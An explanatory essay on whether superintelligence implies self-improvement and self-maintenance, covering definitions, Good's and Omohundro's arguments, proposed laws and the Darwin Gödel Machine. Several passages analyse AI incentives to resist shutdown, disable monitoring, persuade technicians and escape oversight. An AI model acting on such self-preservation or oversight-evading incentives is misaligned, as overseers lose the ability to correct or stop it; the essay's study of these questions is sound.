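# Self-modification, self-maintenance and the loss of human understanding in superintelligent systems

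## What the terms mean and where the idea came from

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Descriptions of such a system often say that it can improve itself and keep itself running without people, and they usually add that nobody will understand how it works any more. These ideas are older than the electronic computer. Any one of them can be true of a system without the others, but writers have tended to state them together, which makes it easy to assume that they must all be true or all be false.

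### How developers make an AI model

Most current AI uses neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain. Information passes through layers of simple processing units ("neurons"), and each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine what it produces for a given input.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages how developers obtain a network's weights. First, they collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. Then, in pre-training, they run the examples through the network, and each time it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the strengths of various connections to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting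 network contains patterns that no programmer put there. In a network for images, for instance, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

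A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To make it useful, developers surround it with ordinary software, called scaffolding or a harness, that gives it tools, memory and instructions. GPT-5, for example, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Programmers can write a harness line by line and read it back, whereas training produces the model's weights. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after training, and only the text the model receives changes between conversations, including whatever the harness has stored in memory.

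OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge. Those behaviours are hard to work out from the finished network, the paper adds, because each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs at once.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small example of this in practice. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, which looked harmless. Some months and several model versions later, the habit had grown, and investigators found that it clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage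 a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score answers containing either word higher than answers to the same problems without them.

Developers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate outside it. According to OpenAI, a habit learned in one condition can transfer to others, and reusing model-written answers as training examples then entrenches it. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added a temporary instruction to the harness of Codex, its coding tool, to reduce the mentions.

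This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the stakes were low, but it illustrates the general situation well. No programmer had written a rule about goblins, so there was no line to delete, and it took an investigation to find the source of the behaviour. By contrast, the stopgap instruction was plain text that anyone could read, and OpenAI published the command for removing it.

### Four pairs that are easy to confuse

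A system modifies itself when it alters one of its own parts and keeps running. It builds a successor when it designs or trains a new model, wholly or partly, which may leave the old model unchanged. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort present-day self-modifying systems by the layer they alter: the prompt, the stored memory and skills, the weights, or the code of the harness. Some of these changes need few resources and happen quickly. For example, a rewritten note in memory can take effect in the next conversation. A new leading model needs a data centre and a training run of weeks or months, which gives the people in charge something to inspect and a chance to refuse. The distinction is less clear for changes to the weights, since a system that retrains a copy of itself and hands its work to the copy has arguably both modified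 itself and built a successor.

Whichever route a system takes, the change is intentional only if the system acts on some representation of itself to make that change. The goblins apparently passed from one generation of models into the training data of the next without any system aiming for that to happen. Influencing a successor is therefore much weaker than designing one.

Recursive self-improvement also differs from self-improvement in general. Improvement is recursive when each gain increases the ability to make the next one. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs, and it stops improving when its training method can take it no further. Zhang and colleagues use a three-level scale that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. The lowest level is mere self-modification, as when a computer virus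 keeps altering its own code without working any better. At the middle level, a system improves its performance within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns. At the highest level, it improves its ability to improve. Yampolskiy calls the middle level "weak recursive self-improvement", although it need not be recursive by the definition above.

Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current language models in the middle and hold that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top. Much depends on what counts as the system. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that recursive improvement can involve a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and does not require one program to rewrite its own code. This is also how they read the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design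 better machines. They separate three claims: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI can strengthen this assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence that AI assists research is not evidence that the process can sustain itself. A model that halves the time spent writing code may not speed up development if experiments still have to wait for scarce computers. Even a self-sustaining process need not be fast, since each gain may be smaller than the one before.

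Self-maintenance is a system's ability to detect and repair its own faults and secure the inputs it runs on, without human help. Wanting to survive is a motive, and neither implies the other. For example, skin heals a cut without anyone deciding that it should, and a patient on a ventilator may want to live but be unable to keep himself alive without it.

Between the ability and the motive lies a possibility that matters a good deal for AI: continued operation can be useful to a goal that has nothing to do with survival. Sienicki and Sienicki put this as a comparison between two courses of action. Let V stand for the expected value of a course of action by the system's own criterion, given what has happened so far. The criterion favours staying in operation whenever

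V(continue) > V(accept interruption).

Neither side of the inequality includes a term for a wish to live. A delivery robot scored only on parcels delivered, for example, satisfies the inequality halfway through its round because it will score higher if it keeps running than if it is switched off. The inequality can fail to hold, since the task may be finished, another machine may be able to take over, or the criterion may itself give weight to interruption by an authorised person. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that where the inequality does hold, it describes an idealised incentive. Whether a trained system acts on that incentive, and whether it has any means of preventing its own shutdown, are separate questions for experiment. So a data centre that replaced its own failed parts would not be evidence of a will to live, and a model that resisted shutdown in a test might still be unable to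 replace a failed chip.

People also speak of losing the understanding of AI, which implies that somebody once had it. That is true of some machines. The programmers who wrote an old payment system may have understood every line of it before they retired. But when Turing (1950) set out which machines could take part in his imitation game, he wanted to include machines that work but whose engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate, because the method used to build them was largely experimental. A trained neural network fits this description closely. For example, nobody at OpenAI had known why the models favoured goblins, so there was no earlier understanding to lose.

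The same developers know a great deal about such a network, including its data, its rewards and its overall design, but they can lose that knowledge when people leave or records are poor. A company can guard against this by keeping documents and experts. Knowing how a system was built is different from knowing why it behaves as it does, however, and if an explanation of its behavior never existed, somebody has to discover it.

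### The idea in two early stories

In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people live underground, one to a cell, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, music and conversation. The Machine repairs itself with a part called the Mending Apparatus. When Kuno climbs to the surface through a forgotten ventilation shaft, the apparatus closes the gap he left in the tunnel and sends out long white worms, which drag him back down along with anything else that is loose. The Machine also changes over time, and Kuno complains that it develops "but not on our lines".

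Forster describes how people lost their understanding of the Machine. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until nobody in the world "understood the monster as a whole". The "master brains" who had once understood all of it left full directions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a portion of them.

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine collapses because its self-maintenance fails. The music develops strange sighs, the fruit turns mouldy, the bath water stinks, and people complain for a while and then get used to it. The responsible committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending only when beds fail to appear all over the world. By then no one can do the work by hand, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France. If nothing can repair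 the repair mechanism automatically, the system will eventually need a person to fix it. Little in the story suggests that the Machine is cleverer than the people it serves, so Forster could imagine self-repair and general human ignorance without superintelligence.

Between Forster's story and Asimov's, the mathematician John von Neumann made one part of the idea more exact. In the late 1940s he asked how a machine could produce another as complex as itself, when artificial machines seemed able to make only simpler things. According to Zhang and colleagues, he answered that machines below a critical size build only machines less complex than themselves, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complex. A machine above that size would need two components, a working mechanism and a tape that describes that mechanism. Von Neumann never defined what he meant by complexity,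 so the threshold has no numerical value. He also asked only about machines producing other machines, and left open whether a machine could maintain itself or whether anyone would understand it.

Isaac Asimov's 1956 story *The Last Question* features Multivac, a computer that clearly surpasses its makers at many tasks. By 2061 it has helped design spaceships and worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight. It adjusts and corrects itself because nothing human could do so "quickly enough or even adequately enough". Speed and competence are separate reasons, since a pause would help an overseer who is too slow but not one who is incompetent. Multivac's two attendants have only a vague notion of the general plan of its circuits. They feed it data, put questions into a suitable form and translate the answers.

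Much later in the story, the computers build successors instead of adjusting themselves. Each Universal AC (the name for a computer serving all the galaxies) spends a million years or more gathering the data to design and build a better one, and no human has helped make one for ages. Human understanding also declines. Multivac's attendants had at least a rough idea of its layout, but the people who consult the Universal AC cannot imagine what form it has.

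The order of causes differs between the stories. Forster's people stop understanding the Machine because it makes life comfortable and divides its servants into specialists. In Asimov's story, the circuits become too complex for any one person to understand, so the computer has to correct itself. Both orders are coherent, but neither story is evidence that such a combination of properties is likely, because Forster and Asimov were free to choose how their stories turned out.

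Three questions therefore need answers from elsewhere. Is a system's ability to improve and maintain itself part of what "superintelligence" means, or does it only tend to come with great intelligence? How close have actual systems come to improving or maintaining themselves? If the people responsible for a system can no longer explain it, how much of their ability to notice and judge what it does, and to correct or stop it, do they also lose?

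## Does superintelligence include the power to improve and maintain itself?

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving". News outlets disagreed about what the word meant. Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, took it to mean an "advanced, self-improving AI" that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. Outlook India, in *Beyond Human Intelligence*, used Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's definition, "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", and described recursive self-improvement as a possibility associated with it.

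If the definition of superintelligence includes self-improvement, a machine that cannot improve itself is not superintelligent, however clever it is. If the definition covers only performance, such a machine may well be superintelligent, and there must be some other reason to expect a superintelligence to improve itself. The reason could be logical. Self-improvement might follow from the definition without being part of it, as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from the definition of a triangle. The reason could also be causal, because self-improvement may be the most likely way for a superintelligence to come about, or a likely use for one that already exists. A definition alone cannot support a causal claim, which needs evidence about how people build AI.

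People easily switch between these claims. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on superintelligence in November 2026. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), the ban covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously, which makes self-improvement part of the definition. But Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, described self-improvement as the cause of superintelligence when he defended the ban. He said that AI does a growing share of AI training, and that superintelligence would appear once the share reached essentially 100%. If self-improvement is only a cause, a superintelligence might also arise in some other way and lack the ability to improve itself, and the ordinance would not cover it.

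### The definitions compared

The oldest definition in common use concerns performance alone. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom also focused on performance in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He wrote of a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". He treated a "seed AI" that creates smarter and smarter versions of itself as one type of scenario for reaching superintelligence, and allowed that the transition might instead be gradual and involve many systems.

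The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more exact standard in *Superintelligent*. He defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either better than all humans by a significant margin or as good as it is possible to be. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. He adds that calling something superintelligent will "usually imply" that it has all the properties of an advanced agent, meaning a very capable system that pursues goals. He therefore expects a superintelligence to have these properties but doesn't make them part of the definition. He also leaves its history out of the definition, though he thinks people who discuss a superintelligence are probably supposing either that an intelligence explosion has happened or that a long period of progress has led up to it.

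*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a stricter definition. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. At a minimum, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The researchers fix the year because people could otherwise match any machine by building an ASI and giving it the problem. They list four routes from human-level AI to ASI, which can operate together: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. A system that arrived by one of the first three routes would still count as an ASI.

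Behind this informal definition is a mathematical one, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They score an agent π by its average performance across all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. The formula does not refer to the agent's ability to alter itself. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run. AIXI learns from what it observes, but no change to its design could raise its score, so it cannot improve itself in this sense. A definition that required continual self-improvement would therefore exclude the most intelligent agent on this scale.

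Definitions in proposed laws vary more. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the US Senate in September 2025. Under the bill, a system is an artificial superintelligence if it exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of the following characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
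- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It has at least a potential ability to "independently modify or enhance its own functions", in such a way that it might escape human control or oversight.

The bill's definition requires all of its conditions to be met, so self-modification is part of what superintelligence means here. However, a system needs only a potential capacity to modify itself, and it also counts if someone could easily alter it to have one. Because the definition says "modify" or "enhance", the change need not be an improvement, so a system that could disable its own monitoring without getting better at anything might qualify. The definition has a small role in the bill. Developers' duties and fines depend on whether they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the government's testing programme would study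 superintelligence and propose options for it.

By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence without mentioning self-modification or self-maintenance in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of a proposed ban. Their offices announced the proposal on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that bills are now in committee in both chambers. Under the summary's definition, a system has to meet only one of two tests. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system might need to modify or maintain itself to disempower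 humanity, but that would have to be shown separately, since rulers have often depended on the people they ruled.

The most demanding definition comes from a proposal to measure autonomy in levels. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, borrows the idea from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. Level 0 is fixed automation and level 5 is superintelligence. Chojecki combines ten scores, for abilities such as planning, memory and self-revision, into a capability index C between 0 and 1. He then defines a self-improvement coefficient

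κ = dC/dR,

where R is the total resources spent so far, so κ is the gain in capability for each unit of resources. To count as self-improvement, the gain has to come from the system's own changes. In his example, an agent adds a new indexing tool and its score on a set of test tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84. An unmodified copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so the change earns credit only for the remaining 0.04.

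At level 5, a system must outperform panels of experts on at least 95% of task families. It must also keep adding useful tools and revising itself at a high rate, and its returns must not be falling for most kinds of task. A system that never changes meets this last condition, because its κ stays at zero. But it still fails to reach level 5, because it scores zero for self-revision. The index is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the whole index zero.

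Chojecki also uses two tests that he calls closure. A system passes the maintenance test at level 2 if it keeps at least 80% of its capability for seven days, without human patches, while interfaces and software libraries change around it. It passes the expansion test if it finds and installs a new kind of tool that helps it, and the benefit disappears when someone disables the tool. Level 4 requires a system to keep passing both tests. The tests concern software, so a system could pass them in a data centre run by human technicians. Engineers who study self-reproducing machines instead use "closure" to mean the share of its own needs that a system can produce.

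| Definition | What the system must match or surpass | Improving or modifying itself | Maintaining itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any person, at all intellectual activities | Absent, but Good infers that it could design better machines | Absent |
| Bostrom | The best human brains, in every significant cognitive domain | Absent; one possible route | Absent |
| Yudkowsky | All humans, or the best possible performance, in all cognitive domains | Absent | Absent |
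| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts, at virtually all tasks | Absent; one of four routes | Absent |
| S. 2938 | Human performance in most domains or tasks | Necessary, as a potential capacity to modify or enhance its functions | Absent, though long autonomous operation is necessary |
| Sanders and Casar | Human performance in a broad range of domains, or the ability to disempower humanity | Absent | Absent |
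| Chojecki | Panels of experts, on at least 95% of task families | Necessary | Software upkeep, at levels 2 and 4 |

Some definitions of superintelligence include self-improvement, mostly recent ones written for lawmakers or for measurement. The definitions that the literature mainly uses leave it out. None of the definitions requires a system to keep its own hardware running. They also differ in how much a system must be good at: "all", "virtually all", "most" or "a broad range". Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told Indiana Public Media that a ban written in such terms resembles an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". His objection is about enforcement, but the choice between "all" and "most" also determines whether self-improvement follows from the definition by logic alone.

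### Good's argument from machine design

Good argued that it does follow, or at least that the ability to design better machines does:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

He then concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in a later book excerpted on Bookmate).

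Premise 1 is a definition, so nobody can refute it, but it may not describe anything that people will build. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, said that some people regard the leading systems as pattern-matchers, poorly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement may require. Others, he said, think these systems have absorbed enough human ideas to prototype and test designs quite unlike their own. If the doubters are right, such systems are not ultraintelligent and Good's inference does not apply to them, though it would still hold for any machine that fitted his definition.

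A more serious difficulty is that Good compares the machine with "any man" individually, while companies design today's leading AI models with large staffs, a great deal of equipment and the help of earlier models. A machine could design AI better than any one of these people but worse than all of them working together. Genewein and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing ASI with organised groups of experts. But their imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, and a company designing AI in 2026 has much better tools, so an ASI that met their standard might still not outperform its own makers.

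The inference also depends on the word "every". A system that surpasses people in most domains, as in S. 2938, or even in virtually all of them, might not surpass them in AI design. That would be odd in practice, because AI design draws on mathematics, programming and the planning of experiments, at which such a system would presumably excel. But this is a judgement about which abilities tend to go together, so it can make the conclusion likely but not certain.

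Premise 2 is true of design in the narrow sense, but a design still has to be turned into a machine. A leading model needs a long training run on many chips, and more thought does not by itself supply the chips. The word "design" also suggests reasoning out a plan from principles, and Good believed that building an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Developers have since made much progress by training networks and seeing what works. A brilliant designer has a large advantage where progress comes from insight, but a smaller one where it comes from running many expensive experiments, although a good designer would waste fewer of them.

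Designers also have to decide what "better" means. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain suggests that each new AI might be asked to refine the definition, and that after a few generations the AIs could be quite different from the original. They might be improvements by a standard that nobody would have accepted at the start.

There is also a gap in the conclusion. "Even better machines" could mean machines better than those people design, which is all that follows from the premises, but an explosion needs machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. Defenders can add that people designed the first such machine and that it was the best they could do. A designer who surpasses people should be able to improve on their best, and so on itself. This reply works if surpassing people at design means being able to produce things they could never produce, but not if it only means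 producing the same things faster. A system that could repeat ten years of its makers' work in a week, and then got stuck where they had, would far surpass them as a designer by most people's standards, yet be unable to design anything better than itself.

Finally, an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow from the fact that a machine "could design" better ones. The machine must also do the work, because somebody asks or because its own goals favour it, and somebody or something must build the result. Chojecki offers a theorem that a level-3 system, which he calls "baby AGI", reaches superintelligence after a finite amount of resources. But he assumes that each of the system's scores keeps rising at or above some fixed rate until it passes the required threshold, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Judging whether real improvement behaves like that requires models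 of growth and the data behind them.

A substantial part of Good's argument still holds. A system that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would surpass them at designing AI, and it could probably improve on its own design if it had the necessary equipment. That would let it build successors, but to modify itself it would also need access to its own code or weights, which its owners might withhold.

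Nobody seems to have made an equally famous argument for self-maintenance, but it is easy to construct one. Diagnosing a fault is an intellectual activity, so a superintelligence would be better than any engineer at working out why a cooling pump had failed and what to do about it. But replacing the pump takes hands and a spare pump, which intelligence alone does not provide. The definition of superintelligence therefore implies that a system would know how to maintain itself, but not that it would have the means to do so.

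### Why almost any goal might favour self-improvement and survival

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of very different designs would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them. In his example, even a robot whose only goal was to play good chess would resist being switched off, unless its designers took special precautions. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name "instrumental convergence", arguing that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

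The argument has roughly four premises. First, the system has a goal that the future can satisfy to a greater or lesser extent. Second, it chooses actions by their expected contribution to that goal. Third, for almost any such goal, it will achieve more if it is more capable and if it keeps running. Fourth, it can recognise this. It will therefore improve and preserve itself, unless doing so would set back the goal more than advance it. The argument doesn't require the system to love life or cleverness for its own sake, and neither does Sienicki and Sienicki's comparison between continuing and accepting interruption.

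The qualification about cost matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that a system has T hours for a job and could spend s of them on improving itself, after which it would work 1 + g times as fast. The improvement pays only if

(T − s)(1 + g) > T, that is, if g > s/(T − s).

If a system has 100 hours to work, spending ten of them on self-improvement lets it get more done only if it becomes more than about 11% faster. If it has only 12 hours, it must become more than six times as fast. With no deadline, almost any lasting gain eventually makes up for the time spent. So an equally intelligent system has a strong incentive to improve itself when its goal is open-ended, but a weak incentive or none for many short jobs.

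Bostrom noted limits of this kind. If acquiring knowledge and intelligence takes resources, an agent may prefer less of them, and one that can rely on expert advice may need little of its own. An agent that cares about a result can also accept being replaced by a successor that pursues the same result, so it has reason to preserve itself only if the pursuit of its goal depends on it. The incentives to improve itself and to keep pursuing its goals can conflict, because an agent has reason to refuse an improvement that might change those goals.

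The first two steps are open to more fundamental doubts. A trained model may have a collection of habits that suit different situations rather than a stable goal of the required sort. Developers might also succeed in training a goal that includes deference to people. Omohundro's wording allows for this, since he describes a drive as a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it.

High intelligence makes the fourth step safer to assume, but only for a system that already satisfies the first and second. Yudkowsky holds that a superintelligence should be at least "instrumentally efficient" relative to humans. If a person can see a better way to serve the system's goal than the plan we attribute to it, that is strong evidence that we have attributed the wrong plan. So if upgrading its hardware would obviously help it, we should not assume that it will fail to notice. But this reasoning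 presupposes a goal, and excellent performance does not imply that a system has one.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler based an alternative picture on this point, which he called comprehensive AI services. He described a large and growing set of AI services, each performing a task of limited scope and duration, instead of one agent that can do everything. One service might translate text, another design a circuit, and another look for flaws in the design. Some would help develop new services. Together, they could do everything a superintelligence is supposed to do.

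In Drexler's account, AI progress can be recursive, with better services helping to produce better services, even though no single service works on itself or has a stake in the whole. A service that designs a circuit stops when the circuit is finished, and it has no reason to secure its own power supply for next year because its task does not extend that far. Good's conclusion about the design of better machines therefore still holds, but Omohundro's conclusion about machines that protect themselves does not apply to these services.

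Whether such a collection counts as a superintelligence depends on the definition, so part of the disagreement on this question is about words. Genewein and colleagues expressly allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and they consider, as one possibility, a mixture of specialists and generalists organised by something like a market. The definition in S. 2938 fits Drexler's picture badly because it involves long autonomous operation in pursuit of broad objectives.

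The rest is about what people will choose to build. Customers pay for systems that can pursue a broad objective for a long time with little supervision, since someone has to put limited services together. Services can also be connected so closely that the whole behaves like an agent. This reply gets some support from the direction of the industry, where Outlook India reports that Anthropic is delegating a growing share of its development work to AI agents. But people still decide what those agents work on, and agents that do narrowly defined jobs for a company are close to what Drexler had in mind. His objection succeeds against the claim that any superintelligence must want to improve and preserve itself, but it is much less secure as a forecast of what people will build.

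### Five test cases

Imagined cases can show whether properties are separable, which arguments about likelihood tend to obscure.

Suppose a company trains a model, fixes its weights, gives it no memory between conversations and allows it only to answer questions. Its answers are better than those of any team of experts. It looks superintelligent by a performance definition such as Bostrom's, and Good's inference applies because it can design a better model when engineers ask. Yet it never changes itself, and it acts only when asked. It scores zero on Chojecki's scale. Under S. 2938, its status would depend on whether someone could "easily" give it memory, tools and the ability to alter itself.

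A fair objection to this case is that learning from long experience is itself a cognitive activity, one that people do well, and a system that starts afresh in every conversation may not be able to surpass them at it. If so, a superintelligence needs some lasting memory and is not entirely frozen. Writing to memory is self-modification in the broad sense, since stored memory is one of the layers that Zhang and colleagues list. But it falls well short of recursive self-improvement, just as a doctor does not redesign her brain by remembering her patients.

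The second case is a fast brain emulation. Bostrom describes scanning a brain in thin slices, building a detailed three-dimensional map from the scans, and running the map on a computer using models of how the basic elements work. He also says an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. At that speed, an emulated mathematician would live through a year of thought in about half a minute. She would work faster than any colleague, but it is less clear that she would be superintelligent, because a problem that was beyond her before the scan might stay beyond her after a thousand subjective years. She could be copied, memories included, and a large team of copies would come closer to meeting the standard of Genewein and colleagues.

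The emulation shows that a mind can be software without knowing how to rewrite itself. Engineers could build her by copying parts whose individual behaviour they understand, without a theory of how the parts produce mathematics, and she would understand that no better than they did. But she would have plenty of time to study the question and backup copies to test her ideas on, so she might well learn to improve herself later. She would also have lost some of her ability to maintain herself, because her body repaired itself and found its own food, and her computer does neither.

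A superintelligence could outthink whole research institutes while running in an ordinary data centre, where technicians replace failed chips and a utility company supplies the power. It would meet every definition in the table that does not require self-modification, and could meet the others if it had suitable access to its own software. If the technicians left permanently, it would eventually stop. This dependence might be temporary, since it could design robots to do their work, but it would still need people until somebody built enough of them. Those people would not necessarily be in charge. Bostrom lists persuasion and manipulation among the things at which a superintelligence would excel, and a system that could persuade technicians to keep it running would not need to replace them.

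A bacterium, by contrast, maintains itself but has nothing anyone would call general intelligence. It repairs its DNA, renews its membrane, takes in food and divides without help. Populations of bacteria also improve over generations, as when they become resistant to an antibiotic, though no bacterium represents itself or intends the change. Self-maintenance by itself is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

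The last case is a weak program that rewrites its own code. For example, a program that sorts lists might try small random edits to its sorting routine and keep any edit that gives correct results faster. It improves for a while, but each gain leaves it no better at finding the next one, because its method of random editing stays the same. It stops improving once it has found the fastest routine it can reach this way. Under S. 2938, this program would at most meet the condition about modifying its own functions, which is not enough because the bill requires all the conditions together.

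These examples show that superintelligence, understood as performance, does not require either ability, since the frozen system and the one with technicians lack at least one of them, and that neither ability is enough to make a system superintelligent, as with the bacterium and the sorting program. They cannot show how often superintelligence and these abilities will occur together. A company that owned the frozen system would have an obvious commercial reason to ask it for a better one, and a superintelligence that depended on technicians might be asked to automate their work. The outcome would depend largely on what people requested and whether they gave the system access to its weights, to computers and to machinery.

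Drafters of a law must decide which of these cases it should cover. The Bloomington ban probably would not cover the frozen system, unless a court read "capable of" improving itself to include what the system could do with access to its own weights. The test of human-level performance in the Sanders and Casar summary would cover it. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a different sort of bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Banning the ability itself avoids having to decide how intelligent is too intelligent, but the drafters would need wording that covers an AI company's automated research and excludes a program that has learned to sort lists a little faster.

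## How AI systems change themselves today

A law against self-improving AI would have to deal with systems that already exist. Most of these systems do more than tune their own sorting routines but much less than design a successor without human help. They differ mainly in how deep in the system the changed part is, from a note that a user can delete to a chip that takes years to design and manufacture.

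| Part | What goes in | What changes | Test | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | Earlier conversations, corrections, mistakes | Text that the model reads before it answers | Usually none, beyond whether later answers improve | Usually nobody, though a user can often read and delete the text |
| Harness | The harness's own code and records of failed tasks | Tools and working procedures, written as ordinary code | Automatic scoring on a set of tasks | In experiments, a rule that people wrote beforehand; in companies, often an engineer |
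| Weights | Training examples, some of which a model wrote or selected | The numbers inside the network | Scores before and after training | In experiments, a rule; for products, the developer's staff |
| A successor's training | Research ideas, code, data, rewards, computing time | A new set of weights | Small trial runs, then tests of the finished model | The developer's staff |
| Chips | Circuit designs | The hardware that later models run on | Simulation and checks of correctness, then manufacture | Chip engineers |

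### Memory, instructions and the harness

When a user tells a chatbot with memory about a nut allergy, the software around the model can save a sentence about it and insert that sentence into later conversations. The change disappears if the user deletes the sentence. Coding agents keep similar notes about a project, such as which tests are slow. People rarely check each note, and a wrong one can make answers worse until someone corrects it.

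Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require the process to run without continuous human labelling or correction, and each round to build on the results of earlier rounds. A saved allergy meets the first condition but barely meets the second. They allow a separate teacher model or an automatic grader to take part, as long as the loop runs without people once someone has started it. On this reading, the "self" that improves is the whole system of model, grader and training software.

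Changing the harness goes further than writing a note because it alters what the model can do as well as what it knows. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while fixing a software bug. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes such changes over many generations, and its developers published enough detail for outsiders to follow the whole process.

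### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for realistic systems, so the system in the paper tests its rewrites instead. It also keeps many variants at once, an idea borrowed from evolution.

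A run begins with an archive that contains one coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, and a small harness written in the programming language Python. The harness has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. Each of the 80 rounds then goes as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has, and they never drop to zero.
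2. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes one new feature for its harness.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming job and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent.
4. The software scores the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it passes, and on 200 in all if it is among the strongest.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

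The last rule lets a variant stay even if it scores worse than its parent, since it may later produce something better. The best agent's ancestry includes two such drops in score.

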